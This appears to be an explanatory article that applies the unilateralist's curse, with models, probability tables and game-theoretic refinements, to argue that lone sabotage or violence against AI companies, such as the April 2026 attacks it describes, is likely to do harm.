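# The unilateralist's curse as an argument against lone sabotage of AI development

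## The argument and where it comes from

The unilateralist's curse can arise in groups where any one member can take a drastic step without the others' consent. Even if all the members mean well, the group takes harmful steps too often when each acts on their own estimate of whether the step would do good. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas named the effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), with cases in mind such as publishing dangerous scientific findings and trying to alter the climate. The same reasoning applies to a person who fears artificial intelligence (AI) and is considering whether to attack the companies that build it.

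Many people believe that advanced AI could do great harm, including causing human extinction. Suppose that a thousand of them could each, alone, damage an AI company's property or injure somebody who works there, and that all thousand sincerely ask whether doing so would leave the world better off. Their answers will differ because the effects of an attack are hard to foresee. It might delay a project by some weeks, turn the public against everyone who worries about AI, or both. Nearly all of them may conclude that an attack would do harm, but an attacker needs nobody's agreement, so one person with a high enough estimate of the benefit can go ahead regardless of what the other 999 conclude. Since all thousand are estimating the same quantity, the person with the highest estimate, who is the most likely to attack, is also the one whose error most favours attacking.

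The argument from the curse starts from the attacker's own aim, which is to do good, and concerns how likely they are to be achieving it. It doesn't assume that AI is safe, or that the attacker is wicked or stupid. The usual objections to political violence appeal instead to the law or the rights of the victims, which someone who expects human extinction may already have set aside.

### Definitions

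Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, define a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil something regardless of what the others do or think. "Spoil" covers the reverse of the curse, in which any one person can block a plan that needs everyone, such as a treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it.

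The initiative is the act being considered, which here is usually sabotage or violence against an AI developer that one person can carry out alone. "Stopping AI" is not the initiative, because nobody can stop a worldwide industry alone.

The true value of an initiative, written V*, is its actual net effect on the common good. It can be positive or negative, and nobody knows it when deciding whether to act. Each person has only an estimate, which equals V* plus some error. Bostrom and colleagues assume that V* is the same whoever carries out the initiative. For an act of sabotage, V* must include all the consequences: the damage, any delay, injuries, arrests, new laws, and how the public comes to see people who had the same worries but broke no law.

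A naive agent is someone who acts whenever their own estimate of the act's value is above zero. They may have read widely and thought hard about the act, but they are naive because they forget that other people have made estimates too, and that the highest one determines whether the act happens.

In the basic model nobody is selfish, and nobody's judgment is biased towards action; each person's estimate is as likely to fall above the act's true value, V*, as below it. The bias appears only in the group, because any one member can bring the act about for everybody. If V* is negative, a person who underestimates it rightly refrains from acting, but that doesn't stop someone else who overestimates it by enough from going ahead.

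### The winner's curse

The effect resembles an older one in auction theory called the winner's curse. Suppose five people bid for a jar of coins without knowing that it holds $100. Each guesses the value and bids that amount: $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120. The guesses average $100, but the person who bid $120 wins the jar at a $20 loss. The winning bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value because the highest bid wins, and the more bidders there are, the more likely it is that at least one has guessed too high.

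If the same five people make the same errors about an initiative whose true value is −10, their estimates are −30, −20, −10, 0 and +10. Four of them see no reason to act, but the one who estimated +10 goes ahead. This reduces the common good by 10, even though the group's average estimate was again correct.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the two curses have the same basic structure, but a bidder wants a purchase that is good for the bidder, while a person in a unilateralist situation wants what is good for everyone. As a result, the overeager bidder personally bears the loss and discovers it when counting the coins, whereas a mistaken initiative also harms the people who judged it correctly and had no say. A smaller difference is that somebody always wins an auction of this kind, but nobody would have acted on the initiative if all five estimates had been below zero.

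### Origin and first examples

The 2013 text was a working paper of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied large-scale risks. The journal *Social Epistemology* published the finished article in January 2016. Both versions contain the same model and the same proposed remedy, a "principle of conformity" under which people become less ready to act alone. The article has more real-world examples, including the leaks of government documents by Edward Snowden and WikiLeaks, and gene drives, a technique that can spread an altered gene through a whole wild population.

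One example in both versions comes from Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had virtually no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, introduced a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied, destroyed large areas of farmland and became the country's most hated pest. Austin's action was enough to cause this, no matter how many other landowners had not imported rabbits. His motive fits the model less well, since he was also looking forward to the hunting. Bostrom and colleagues also do not claim that other graziers had considered the idea and rejected it.

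The other example is invented, and in it the refusals are explicit. Twenty technologically advanced nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation considers the plan separately, and nineteen decide against it. One calculates that the benefits exceed the costs and releases the aerosols, and the average global temperature falls by almost one degree. Bostrom and colleagues never say that this nation was wrong. A reader who finds it reckless is treating the nineteen refusals as evidence about the plan, as the argument recommends.

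Neither case involves an attack on anyone. Applying the reasoning to sabotage and violence extends it, and events in the United States in the spring of 2026 made that extension practically relevant.

### The attacks of April 2026

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, setting fire to part of an exterior gate. The authorities say the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was injured. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas.

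Federal prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempting to damage and destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026). The complaint alleges that he travelled to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company. California prosecutors added two counts of attempted murder, one for Sam Altman and one for a security guard, and a charge of attempted arson. He faces up to 20 years and up to 10 years on the federal charges, and 19 years to life on the state charges, according to the Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home*.

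In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson (Rodriguez, 2026, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). His public defender says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and is now receiving treatment. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that his diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, which in California can mean treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence was not seeking it at that stage. The judge set the preliminary hearing, at which a court decides whether the evidence justifies a trial, for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). As of that July report, no court had decided any of the charges.

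A few days before the fire in San Francisco, somebody shot at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor who had supported a data centre in his district. The attacker left a note opposing data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems. The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads* reports that thirteen bullets went through Gibson's front door and dates the shooting to 6 April. Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* dates it to 7 April. There is no demonstrable link between the two attacks, and no organisation has claimed either.

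Groups that campaign against AI development quickly condemned the violence. PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more advanced systems until safety measures catch up, said the accused had no role in the group. He had joined its open forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. According to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), PauseAI found no explicit call to violence among them but had flagged one as "ambiguous". Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, called the attack "the opposite of everything we stand for". Stop AI, which wants to end advanced development, said the accused had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would. "Violence will not help," said Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI. The group also disclosed that it had removed co-founders the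 year before over what it called "provocative statements regarding violence".

Opinion outside the organised groups was more divided. Duffy found several users of the social network X who called the attack on Altman's home "justified", and one who called the attacker a hero. Anonymous posts are weak evidence of what anyone would do, but they suggest that people hostile to AI disagree enough about the value of such an attack for some to think it does more good than harm. This much disagreement is enough for the argument to apply.

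Even informed observers disagree about the attack's effects. Fournes feared that violence would discredit an overwhelmingly peaceful movement. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, told Duffy that radical outbursts have made moderates more credible in the past, and that the movement was gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people criticised its fringe. Both could be right, since an attack can improve some campaigners' reputations and ruin others'. Neither man claimed to have measured the attack's overall effect on the common good.

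The San Francisco case is an imperfect illustration in two respects. If the defence is right about psychosis, the case is a poor guide to how a reflective person weighs a drastic act. It also may not have been the work of one person. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in June the police were trying to identify a woman who had telephoned the accused's hotel on his behalf, and who they thought might be a co-conspirator. Mauro Lubrano, who lectures in international relations at the University of Bath, objects more generally to calling such attackers lone wolves, because they belong to "some sort of digital ecosystem". An attack by two conspirators, or by someone whom strangers online have encouraged, is still unilateral, because to act unilaterally is to act without the agreement of the others who could have acted and chose not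 to.

### Which acts the argument covers

People call very different acts "disruptive," and the curse applies more strongly to some than to others.

The argument hardly applies to lawful protest. A march or petition depends on numbers, so one person who overrates the cause adds only one participant, and if most people think it a bad idea, few will join. The argument applies more to civil disobedience, in which people openly break a law to make a point and usually accept the penalty, because one person can block a doorway. But the police can clear it the same afternoon. Bostrom and colleagues say that for acts that can be undone, the problem persists "in a milder form", because people waste effort on undoing them and some damage may occur before anyone notices the mistake.

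The theory applies to leaks. Only one outlet has to decide that the public interest outweighs the risk, so a secret is more likely to come out the more journalists hold it, and a leak can't be undone. But the best-known successful lone acts are leaks, which makes a general rule against leaking hard to defend.

Sabotage, meaning deliberate unlawful damage or disruption intended to slow or stop an AI developer, has no such record to support it in the cases described here. It is narrower than vandalism. Duffy mentions attacks on robotaxis and delivery robots in recent years, but someone who smashes a robotaxi out of irritation isn't trying to hold back AI research. Violence against people is a separate category, though the line can be hard to draw in practice. Someone who sets fire to a home or shoots at one has little control over whether the act harms people or only property. In the San Francisco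 case, the accused man's lawyer has called the act a "property crime, at best", while the district attorney calls it an attempt on two lives.

The argument applies mainly to sabotage and violence against people, because one person can commit either without anyone's consent and the worst results are permanent. Secrecy makes matters worse, because someone planning an arson has every reason to tell no one, whereas a march organiser has to explain the plan to hundreds of people, any of whom may spot a flaw. A forum has good reason to ban talk of violence, as Stop AI's does, but its members then lose the chance to argue with the person who leaves.

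## How the chance of a mistaken act grows with the number of people who could act

In the earlier example, five people weighed an initiative whose true value was −10, and one of them guessed +10 and went ahead. Another five might all have guessed below zero, and no one would have acted. How often a group makes this mistake depends on how harmful the act is, how much people's estimates vary, and how many people could act. Bostrom and colleagues combine these factors in a short mathematical model.

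### The model

N naive agents consider the same initiative. Each agent estimates the initiative's value as V* + d, where V* is the true value and d is that agent's error. The errors are independent, so one agent's error gives no clue to another's.

Suppose V* is negative, so nobody should act. A person acts by mistake only if their error d is greater than −V*, which pushes their estimate above zero. If the initiative is worth −3, someone with an error of +2 estimates its value at −1 and refrains, while someone with an error of +4 estimates it at +1 and acts.

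Let F be the distribution function of the errors, so that F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. The chance that one person's error exceeds −V* is then

p = 1 − F(−V*).

Each person refrains with probability 1 − p. Because the errors are independent, these probabilities multiply, and all N people refrain with probability (1 − p)^N. The act happens unless every one of them refrains, so the chance that it happens is

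P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is even slightly above zero, (1 − p)^N approaches zero as N grows, so P approaches 1. Bostrom and colleagues note an exception when errors have a maximum size and the act is more harmful than that maximum. In that case p is exactly zero, and adding people doesn't raise P. The act would be so plainly terrible that no well-meaning person could mistake it for a good one. Such acts may exist, but it's hard to say where the limit on human misjudgment lies.

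### Numbers

To calculate the chance, Bostrom and colleagues take F to be a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation is roughly the typical size of an error, so V* = −1 describes an act whose harm is about as large as the typical error in judging it.

For such an act p is 15.9%. One person acting on their own judgment would get it right about five times in six. With two people the chance that somebody acts is already 29.2%, with four it is 49.9%, with five 57.8%, and with ten 82.2%. (Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability passes 50% "for just four agents", but four fall just short.)

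When an act is more harmful, it takes a larger group to make a mistake likely. At V* = −3, the chance p that any one person acts by mistake is only 0.135%, or about one in 740. The chance P that at least one person does so still reaches about 50% in a group of 513 and 74% in a group of 1,000.

| True value of the act | 1 person | 5 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 15.9% | 57.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
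| −2 | 2.3% | 10.9% | 90.0% | over 99.9% |
| −3 | 0.135% | 0.67% | 12.6% | 74.1% |
| −4 | 0.003% | 0.016% | 0.32% | 3.1% |

The curse can still lead to very harmful acts when people's errors are large. In the bottom row, a thousand people would very probably all see that an act worth −4 is harmful, but these values are in units of the typical error, which is larger on some questions than on others. If the typical error were three times as big, an act worth −3 would be as likely as the one in the top row, and five people would be enough to make it more likely than not.

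Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives a reason to expect large errors where the stakes are highest. Extreme disasters are rare, so people have little data about them and must rely on theoretical models. Different models lead to very different views of what to do, which makes the curse stronger. Anyone estimating how an attack on a company would change the chance of human extinction has this problem, because there are no past human extinctions to check the estimate against.

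The shape of the bell curve matters too, because the normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare. If errors instead follow a curve with the same standard deviation but fatter tails, such as Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the chance that one person misjudges an act worth −3 rises from 0.135% to about 0.7%. It then takes 100 people to bring P to 50%, compared with 513 under the normal curve. Nobody knows which curve describes people's errors about sabotage, so the figures in the table illustrate how P behaves rather than estimate how likely an attack is.

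A larger group is more likely to carry out an initiative, whether it is good or bad. If V* is +1, each person sees that the initiative is worthwhile with probability 84.1%, and the chance that all five miss it is about one in 10,000.

Suppose that initiatives worth +1 and −1 to the common good come along equally often. One person deciding alone would add 0.34 per initiative on average. Five naive agents would add only 0.21, because they would carry out nearly all the good initiatives but also well over half of the bad ones. A very large group would carry out everything and add nothing on average. Either group would do better to leave the decision to any one member, even though that person is no wiser than the others.

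### The highest estimate

The highest of the N estimates determines whether the act happens, and that estimate tends to lie further above the truth as N grows. If errors are normally distributed, the highest error averages about 1.16 standard deviations among five people and about 1.54 among ten.

Chen and Tyler (1999) give an approximation for the expected largest error in larger groups. It is the point on the bell curve below which a fraction of errors equal to the nth root of 0.5264 falls, where n is the number of people. For 100 people, the root is about 0.9936 and the point is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. For 1,000 people, the point is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean.

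If an act is worth −3, a group of a thousand people is much more likely than a group of a hundred to include someone who mistakenly carries it out. Among a hundred, the most optimistic person typically overestimates the act's value by 2.5 and still concludes that it would do harm. Among a thousand, the most optimistic person typically overestimates by 3.2 and concludes that it would do a little good. Ten times as many people add only about 0.7 to the highest error, but a small increase can be enough to make a harmful act look beneficial to someone.

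Every person in this calculation is unbiased, so if we picked one of them at random we would have no reason to expect an error in either direction. We do have such a reason once we know that somebody has acted, because acting selects for high estimates. (What a careful person should do on realising that theirs may be the highest is a further question, which the model of naive agents leaves out.)

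Bias would change the numbers. If everyone tended to overrate drastic action, even a single person might be likely to act wrongly, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that this would be a separate problem from the curse. If everyone instead underrated drastic action by one standard deviation, an act worth −1 would look like −2 to the average person, and it would take 31 people, rather than five, before it was more likely than not that somebody would act. A general reluctance to take drastic action therefore lowers the risk, but in a large enough group somebody will still act by mistake.

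Mistaken acts don't require selfishness either. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments in which everyone who could bring about an event had the same goal but different information. In some, doctors, judges, elected policymakers and AI researchers responded to scenarios, and in others, laypeople played economic games. The participants generally brought the event about too often. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made them more reluctant to act, but usually not by enough to cancel the tendency to act too often. This reluctance reduced the excess when few people could act and those people knew that the stakes were high.

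### Condorcet's jury theorem

A well-known theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet, describes a group that does better as it grows, so it may seem odd that a group should do worse. In the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its probability of being right approaches certainty.

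Both results can be true of the same people. Each of the five people considering an act worth −1 has a 15.9% chance of thinking it good. A majority is wrong only if at least three of them make that mistake, which happens 3.1% of the time, but the act happens unilaterally if even one of them does, which happens 57.8% of the time. With 101 people, the chance of a mistaken majority is less than one in a billion, while at least one person is almost certain to act.

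The theorem is strictly about votes, though Bostrom and colleagues describe it as a result about a group's average estimate. Averages behave similarly, since if 100 people make independent errors of typical size 1, the typical error of their average is only 0.1. Voting is attractive as a remedy because high and low errors cancel when people pool their estimates, but not when the person with the highest estimate can act alone.

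### When people share their errors

Both the jury theorem and the figures above assume that errors are independent. For people who worry about AI, this is surely false to some degree, because many of them have read the same books, follow the same researchers and discuss the subject in the same few places.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that votes are not necessarily statistically independent just because no voter influenced another. People who decide separately, even if they have never met, can still make the same mistake if something has affected them all, such as a misleading piece of evidence, a common hypothesis, or a set of concepts that makes some possibilities hard to see.

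Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as such a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches only the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. For example, the wind might blow an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, where the jurors can't see how it got there unless the person was present. An observer who knows the defendant is innocent, and learns that the first ten jurors voted for guilt, can infer that the evidence is badly misleading and that the eleventh juror will probably vote the same way. Adding jurors helps correct individual mistakes in interpreting the evidence, but doesn't make the evidence any less misleading.

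The same idea fits easily into the model of the curse. Write each person's error as

d = s + e,

where s is a shared part, the same for everybody, and e is a private part that differs from person to person. Keep the standard deviation of d at 1, so that each individual is exactly as reliable as before.

If errors are wholly private, the earlier results hold. If they are wholly shared, everyone arrives at the same estimate, so either everyone is willing to act or no one is. P then equals p for any N. A thousand people are no more likely than one to carry out an act worth −3, so the curse does not arise.

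In real groups, errors are presumably partly shared and partly private. Suppose each part accounts for half the variance (the square of the standard deviation). With an act worth −3 and 1,000 people, P is about 17%, compared with 74% for independent errors and 0.135% for wholly shared ones. A group of 140 people with independent errors would pose the same risk. Reading the same things can therefore reduce a group's risk to that of a much smaller one, but 17% is still more than a hundred times the risk from a single person. If errors have any private part, and that part can be arbitrarily large, P still approaches 100% as the group grows.

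Shared errors, such as those people might pick up from reading the same forum, also make the group's opinion less useful for correcting individual mistakes. Suppose 100 people estimate the value of an act that is actually worth −1. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates will almost never be above zero. If half the variance is shared, the average will be above zero about 8% of the time. If all of it is shared, that rises to 15.9%, which is no better than asking one person, because everyone makes the same mistake.

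Independent and shared errors also differ in how many people are willing to act. The average number is N times p in every case, which is 1.35 for 1,000 people and an act worth −3. With independent errors, usually nobody or only one or two people are willing. With wholly shared errors, nobody is willing 99.865% of the time, and all thousand are willing the remaining 0.135%. If a single act does all the damage, wholly shared errors are much safer. They are less clearly safer for sabotage, since each additional attacker can add to the harm.

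For a member of such a community who is considering something drastic, the agreement of many other members is weaker evidence than it seems, because a hundred people repeating one author's argument have contributed roughly one judgment between them. If nearly all the members disagree, the person has little reason to discount this on the ground that the others have all absorbed the same timid assumptions, because a dissenter who has read the same authors has probably absorbed much the same assumptions. In the model, s is present in everyone's estimate, so only e, which is all error, can explain why one estimate is higher than the rest.

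A dissenter could fairly reply that the model leaves out people who have escaped the group's error or know something the others don't, and such people do exist. But the dissenter would need to say what they know and why it would change the others' minds. A group's tendency to shared error is no reason to think that someone who disagrees with it has avoided that error, let alone that drastic action is justified.

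Shared influences can lower estimates as well as raise them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a class of models in which each member of a group copies an "opinion leader" with some probability. A widely read writer who treats violence as a reasonable response to AI could then raise many people's estimates at once, and one who explains why it would backfire could lower them. Neither writer would affect the private errors of someone who has stopped listening, and in a large group those errors are the most likely to produce a lone act.

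### Acts that cannot be undone

In the model, everyone decides once. In reality, someone who refrains today can change their mind and act next month, but someone who has already killed a person can't undo it.

The curse gets worse when people can reconsider a harmful act after refusing it, because each new decision is another chance for error. Suppose that four people consider an act worth −1 on five occasions, and that each makes a fresh error every time. Together they make 20 judgments, and the chance that at least one comes out above zero is 96.8%, compared with 49.9% for a single round. Correct refusals in earlier rounds don't prevent the harm if somebody acts in a later one. The 96.8% figure is too high for real people, who tend to carry their errors over from one month to the next, but a new event or a bad week may still change someone's estimate.

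If others can undo the act, a later and better judgment can correct a mistake, and the most optimistic person's decision is no longer final. Bostrom and colleagues mention, though, that people who disagree may waste effort, with one side repeatedly undoing what the other has done.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the process, which meant an enormously powerful explosion might be possible. He correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments. At first he vowed to tell no one, but when war broke out he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's atomic bomb project.

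Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, after coming to believe that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated how likely the United States was to use the weapon offensively. Changing his mind about disclosure had been enough to start the work, but his departure removed only one physicist from it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the original disclosure was a mistake, but whether or not it was, he had no way to take it back.

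Sabotage can have both temporary and lasting effects. A company can usually replace damaged equipment, at some expense and after some delay. Nobody can reverse a death, and it may be very hard to restore the public's trust in a movement after an attack in its name. An attacker who expects the damage to be temporary may therefore be wrong.

### The spoiler case

In the spoiler case, where any one person can block an initiative, the lowest estimate of its value decides the outcome, so the group blocks good initiatives too often.

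The same calculation, with the signs reversed, applies when any one person can block an initiative. If the initiative is worth +1 and errors are normally distributed, each person has a 15.9% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. With five such people, the chance that at least one blocks it is 57.8%. A harmful initiative is unlikely to go ahead, since all five would have to misjudge it.

Bostrom and colleagues take one example from Norse mythology. Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world, alive or dead, would weep for him. Everything did except the giantess Thökk, so Baldr remained in the underworld.

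Bostrom and colleagues give a modern example, the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In 2011 the United States vetoed a draft that condemned Israeli settlements in Palestinian territory, arguing that it would impede peace talks. They allow that some vetoes presumably reflect differing national interests, and to that extent the model doesn't apply. But even five governments that cared only about the common good would sometimes disagree about what served it, and any one of them could then veto a resolution that the other four rightly supported.

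## What being the only one willing to act tells a careful person

A careful person, unlike a naive agent, takes into account that others have judged the same act. The person can do this without knowing who the others are or what they decided, given some idea of how many there are.

Suppose Anna is one of five people who could each carry out an initiative, and she thinks it would do good. If any of the other four acts, the initiative will happen whatever she does. (In the basic model, a second person acting adds nothing.) Her choice makes a difference only if all four refrain. She can't tell whether they will, but she can ignore the cases in which her choice changes nothing and choose as if all four will refrain.

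If the other four are naive, each of them refrains only because their own estimate of the act's value was not above zero. Anna's choice matters only when all four refrain, and in that case four people who share her goal have considered the act and concluded that it would do no net good. She should estimate the act's value on that assumption, which may turn her favourable opinion into an unfavourable one.

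Anna can reason from four refusals that she hasn't observed and that may not exist, much as someone writing a will assumes they are dead without believing it. They make that assumption because a will takes effect only after death.

Careful bidders reason the same way to avoid the winner's curse. Since a bid matters only if it wins, they lower it to what they would expect the item to be worth if they won, which economists call "bid shading". If all five bidders for the $100 jar of coins had bid $20 less than they guessed, the person who guessed $120 would still have won, but would have paid $100 and broken even. Bostrom and colleagues propose that each person in a unilateralist situation should likewise value the initiative assuming that their own estimate is the highest, or the lowest in the spoiler case.

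### How high an estimate should be before acting

A person can also apply the correction by acting only when their estimate exceeds a threshold higher than zero. The right threshold depends on how many people could act and on what initiatives are usually worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate it for a case where the true values of initiatives follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and people's errors follow the same curve. If only one person could act, that person should act on any estimate above zero. If two people could act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above about 1.

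Suppose someone's estimate is exactly +1, the threshold for acting. If nobody else could act, this person should expect the initiative to be worth +0.5, because about half of an unusually high estimate is usually error. But if three others could act and all of them arrived at estimates below +1, their lower estimates offset this person's higher one, and the expected value falls to roughly zero.

The higher threshold prevents many mistakes, but it also prevents some good acts. If an act is worth −1, the threshold cuts the chance that at least one of four people acts from 49.9% to about 9%. If the act is worth +1, the threshold raises the chance that none of them acts from less than 0.1% to about 6%.

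These thresholds are best only if everyone knows how initiatives and errors vary, the errors are independent, and everyone uses the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that the method "might typically be infeasible", because people only approximate ideal reasoners and can seldom value a real initiative with a number that is comparable to someone else's.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" also considers whether agreement could make the correction unnecessary. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot disagree once their conclusions are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. If everyone agreed, nobody would have an unusually high estimate to act on. But people rarely start from the same assumptions, and a person planning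 a crime is in a poor position to collect other people's honest opinions of it, though they can still apply the threshold in private.

### One favourable signal against several unfavourable ones

The reasoning is easier to follow if we replace numerical estimates with a yes or no. Suppose an act is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of n people receives a signal, their own impression of the act. Each signal is correct with probability p, independently of the others. Anna's signal is favourable, and she assumes she is decisive among naive agents, so the other n − 1 signals must be unfavourable.

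If the act is good, Anna's signal is correct and all the others are wrong, which has probability p(1 − p)^(n−1). If the act is bad, hers is wrong and the others are correct, which has probability (1 − p)p^(n−1). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that the act is good:

((1 − p)/p)^(n−2).

The exponent is n − 2 because Anna's favourable signal cancels one of the n − 1 unfavourable ones. With p = 0.75 and n = 5, three unfavourable signals remain, and each divides the odds by three. The odds are then 1 to 27, so the chance that the act is good is 3.6%. Anna would have put it at 75% from her own signal alone.

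When only one of two people is willing to act, their signals cancel and the chance that acting is right is 50%. With three people it is 25%, and with ten it is about one in 6,600. These figures are too low if the others share a source of error, because their refusals then count as fewer separate judgments than there are people refusing. The figures also assume that the others are naive and refuse only when their signals are unfavourable, whereas a careful agent may refuse despite a favourable signal.

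### When everyone is careful

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, considers the case where all n people reason as Anna does. It accepts the mathematics of the curse but objects to a common description of it as something that happens to any well-meaning people who act alone, since the original result applies only to naive agents.

Game theorists call a set of strategies an equilibrium if nobody could do better by changing only their own. Acting whenever one's own signal is favourable is not an equilibrium for three or more people. If the others all followed that rule, Anna's choice would matter only when all their signals were unfavourable. The act would then probably be bad, so she would do better to refrain.

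But it isn't an equilibrium for everyone to refrain regardless of their signals, either. If the others would have refrained anyway, Anna learns nothing about their signals from their inaction. She then has only her own 75% to go on and ought to act. Everyone else can work this out too, and if they all follow the same reasoning, she ought to refrain again.

The post escapes the circle by letting people randomise. Suppose that everyone with an unfavourable signal refrains, and everyone with a favourable one acts with some probability r. Each other person then refrains with probability 1 − pr if the act is good, and 1 − (1 − p)r if it is bad. Anna's inference from being decisive depends on r. If r is high, the others' inaction is strong evidence against the act, and if r is low, it is weak evidence. In equilibrium, r is exactly high enough to leave Anna with even odds that the act is good, so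 that she has no reason to prefer acting or refraining:

p/(1 − p) × [(1 − pr)/(1 − (1 − p)r)]^(n−1) = 1.

For 15 people whose signals are 75% accurate, r is about 15%, so a careful person who thinks the act would do good should still refrain about 85% of the time.

The table compares naive and careful people with signals of this accuracy, when acting wrongly and wrongly refraining are equally bad.

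| People who could act | Chance that a careful person acts on a favourable signal | Bad act happens if all are naive | Bad act happens if all are careful | Good act doesn't happen if all are careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 43% | 76% | 43% | 14% |
| 15 | 15% | 99% | 43% | 18% |
| 100 | 2% | over 99.9% | 42% | 19% |

As the group grows, each careful person becomes less likely to act, which almost exactly offsets the growing number of people. The chance that somebody carries out a bad act approaches about 42% instead of 100%, and the chance that nobody carries out a good one approaches about 19%.

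The post takes this analysis from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), which concerns juries that must be unanimous to convict. In the paper's model, any one juror can force an acquittal, so voting to acquit is like a unilateral act. A juror who thinks the defendant innocent is decisive only if all the others vote to convict, which suggests that the defendant is guilty, so the juror may vote to convict too. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that a unanimity rule can therefore lead to many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person. Convicting the innocent corresponds to missing a good act, and the last column of the table shows the same pattern from five people upwards.

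When people reason carefully, a wrong act is no longer almost certain in a large group, but the risk is still 42%, well above the 25% from one person deciding alone. If good and bad acts are equally common, a large group of careful people makes the wrong choice about 31% of the time, so, like a naive group, it would do better to leave the decision to any one member. A majority vote among 15 people would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Careful people still make errors because they can't pool what they know. Someone with a favourable signal has to guess from silence what the others think, and a random choice is a poor substitute for asking them. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* suggests that Bostrom and colleagues went too far in saying that the curse disappears when people are sufficiently rational.

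The figures depend on how accurate people's judgment is. If signals are only 60% accurate, the chance that someone in a large careful group acts wrongly approaches 56%. That level of accuracy may be more realistic for predictions about how the public and governments would react to an attack.

The chances of acting wrongly and of missing a good act also depend on which mistake is worse. If signals are 75% accurate and a wrong act is twice as bad as missing a good one, the chance of a wrong act approaches 18% as the group grows, and the chance of missing a good act approaches 54%. If a wrong act is three or more times as bad, nobody acts, because even a favourable signal isn't strong enough on its own to justify acting. But if missing a good act is three times as bad as a wrong act, the chance of a wrong act approaches 67%.

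A person who expects human extinction will probably think that wrongly failing to act is much worse than wrongly acting, so this model gives them less reason for restraint. But the model assumes that everyone agrees about how bad each mistake would be. If the other people who could act have the same fears but think that failing to act would be less harmful, the person's estimate of the stakes may also be too high.

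### Whether one person should follow the rule

In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) considered people who have the same preferences, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and can't communicate. He proved that the best strategy they can all share is also an equilibrium, so nobody can improve the expected outcome by departing from it alone.

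The proof relies on the people being interchangeable. Suppose one of them could improve the outcome by changing strategy. Because it makes no difference which of them changes, a small change of the same kind by everyone would also improve the outcome, so the shared strategy could not have been the best one.

Armstrong also found that when the best strategy involves randomising, the equilibrium is weak, meaning that one person can depart from it without making things worse. If Anna, one of the 15 careful people, always acts on a favourable signal while the other 14 keep to 15%, the chance of a wrong act rises by about 13 percentage points, to 55%, and the chance of missing a good act falls by the same amount, to 5%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, and good and bad acts are equally common, the group makes mistakes as often as before.

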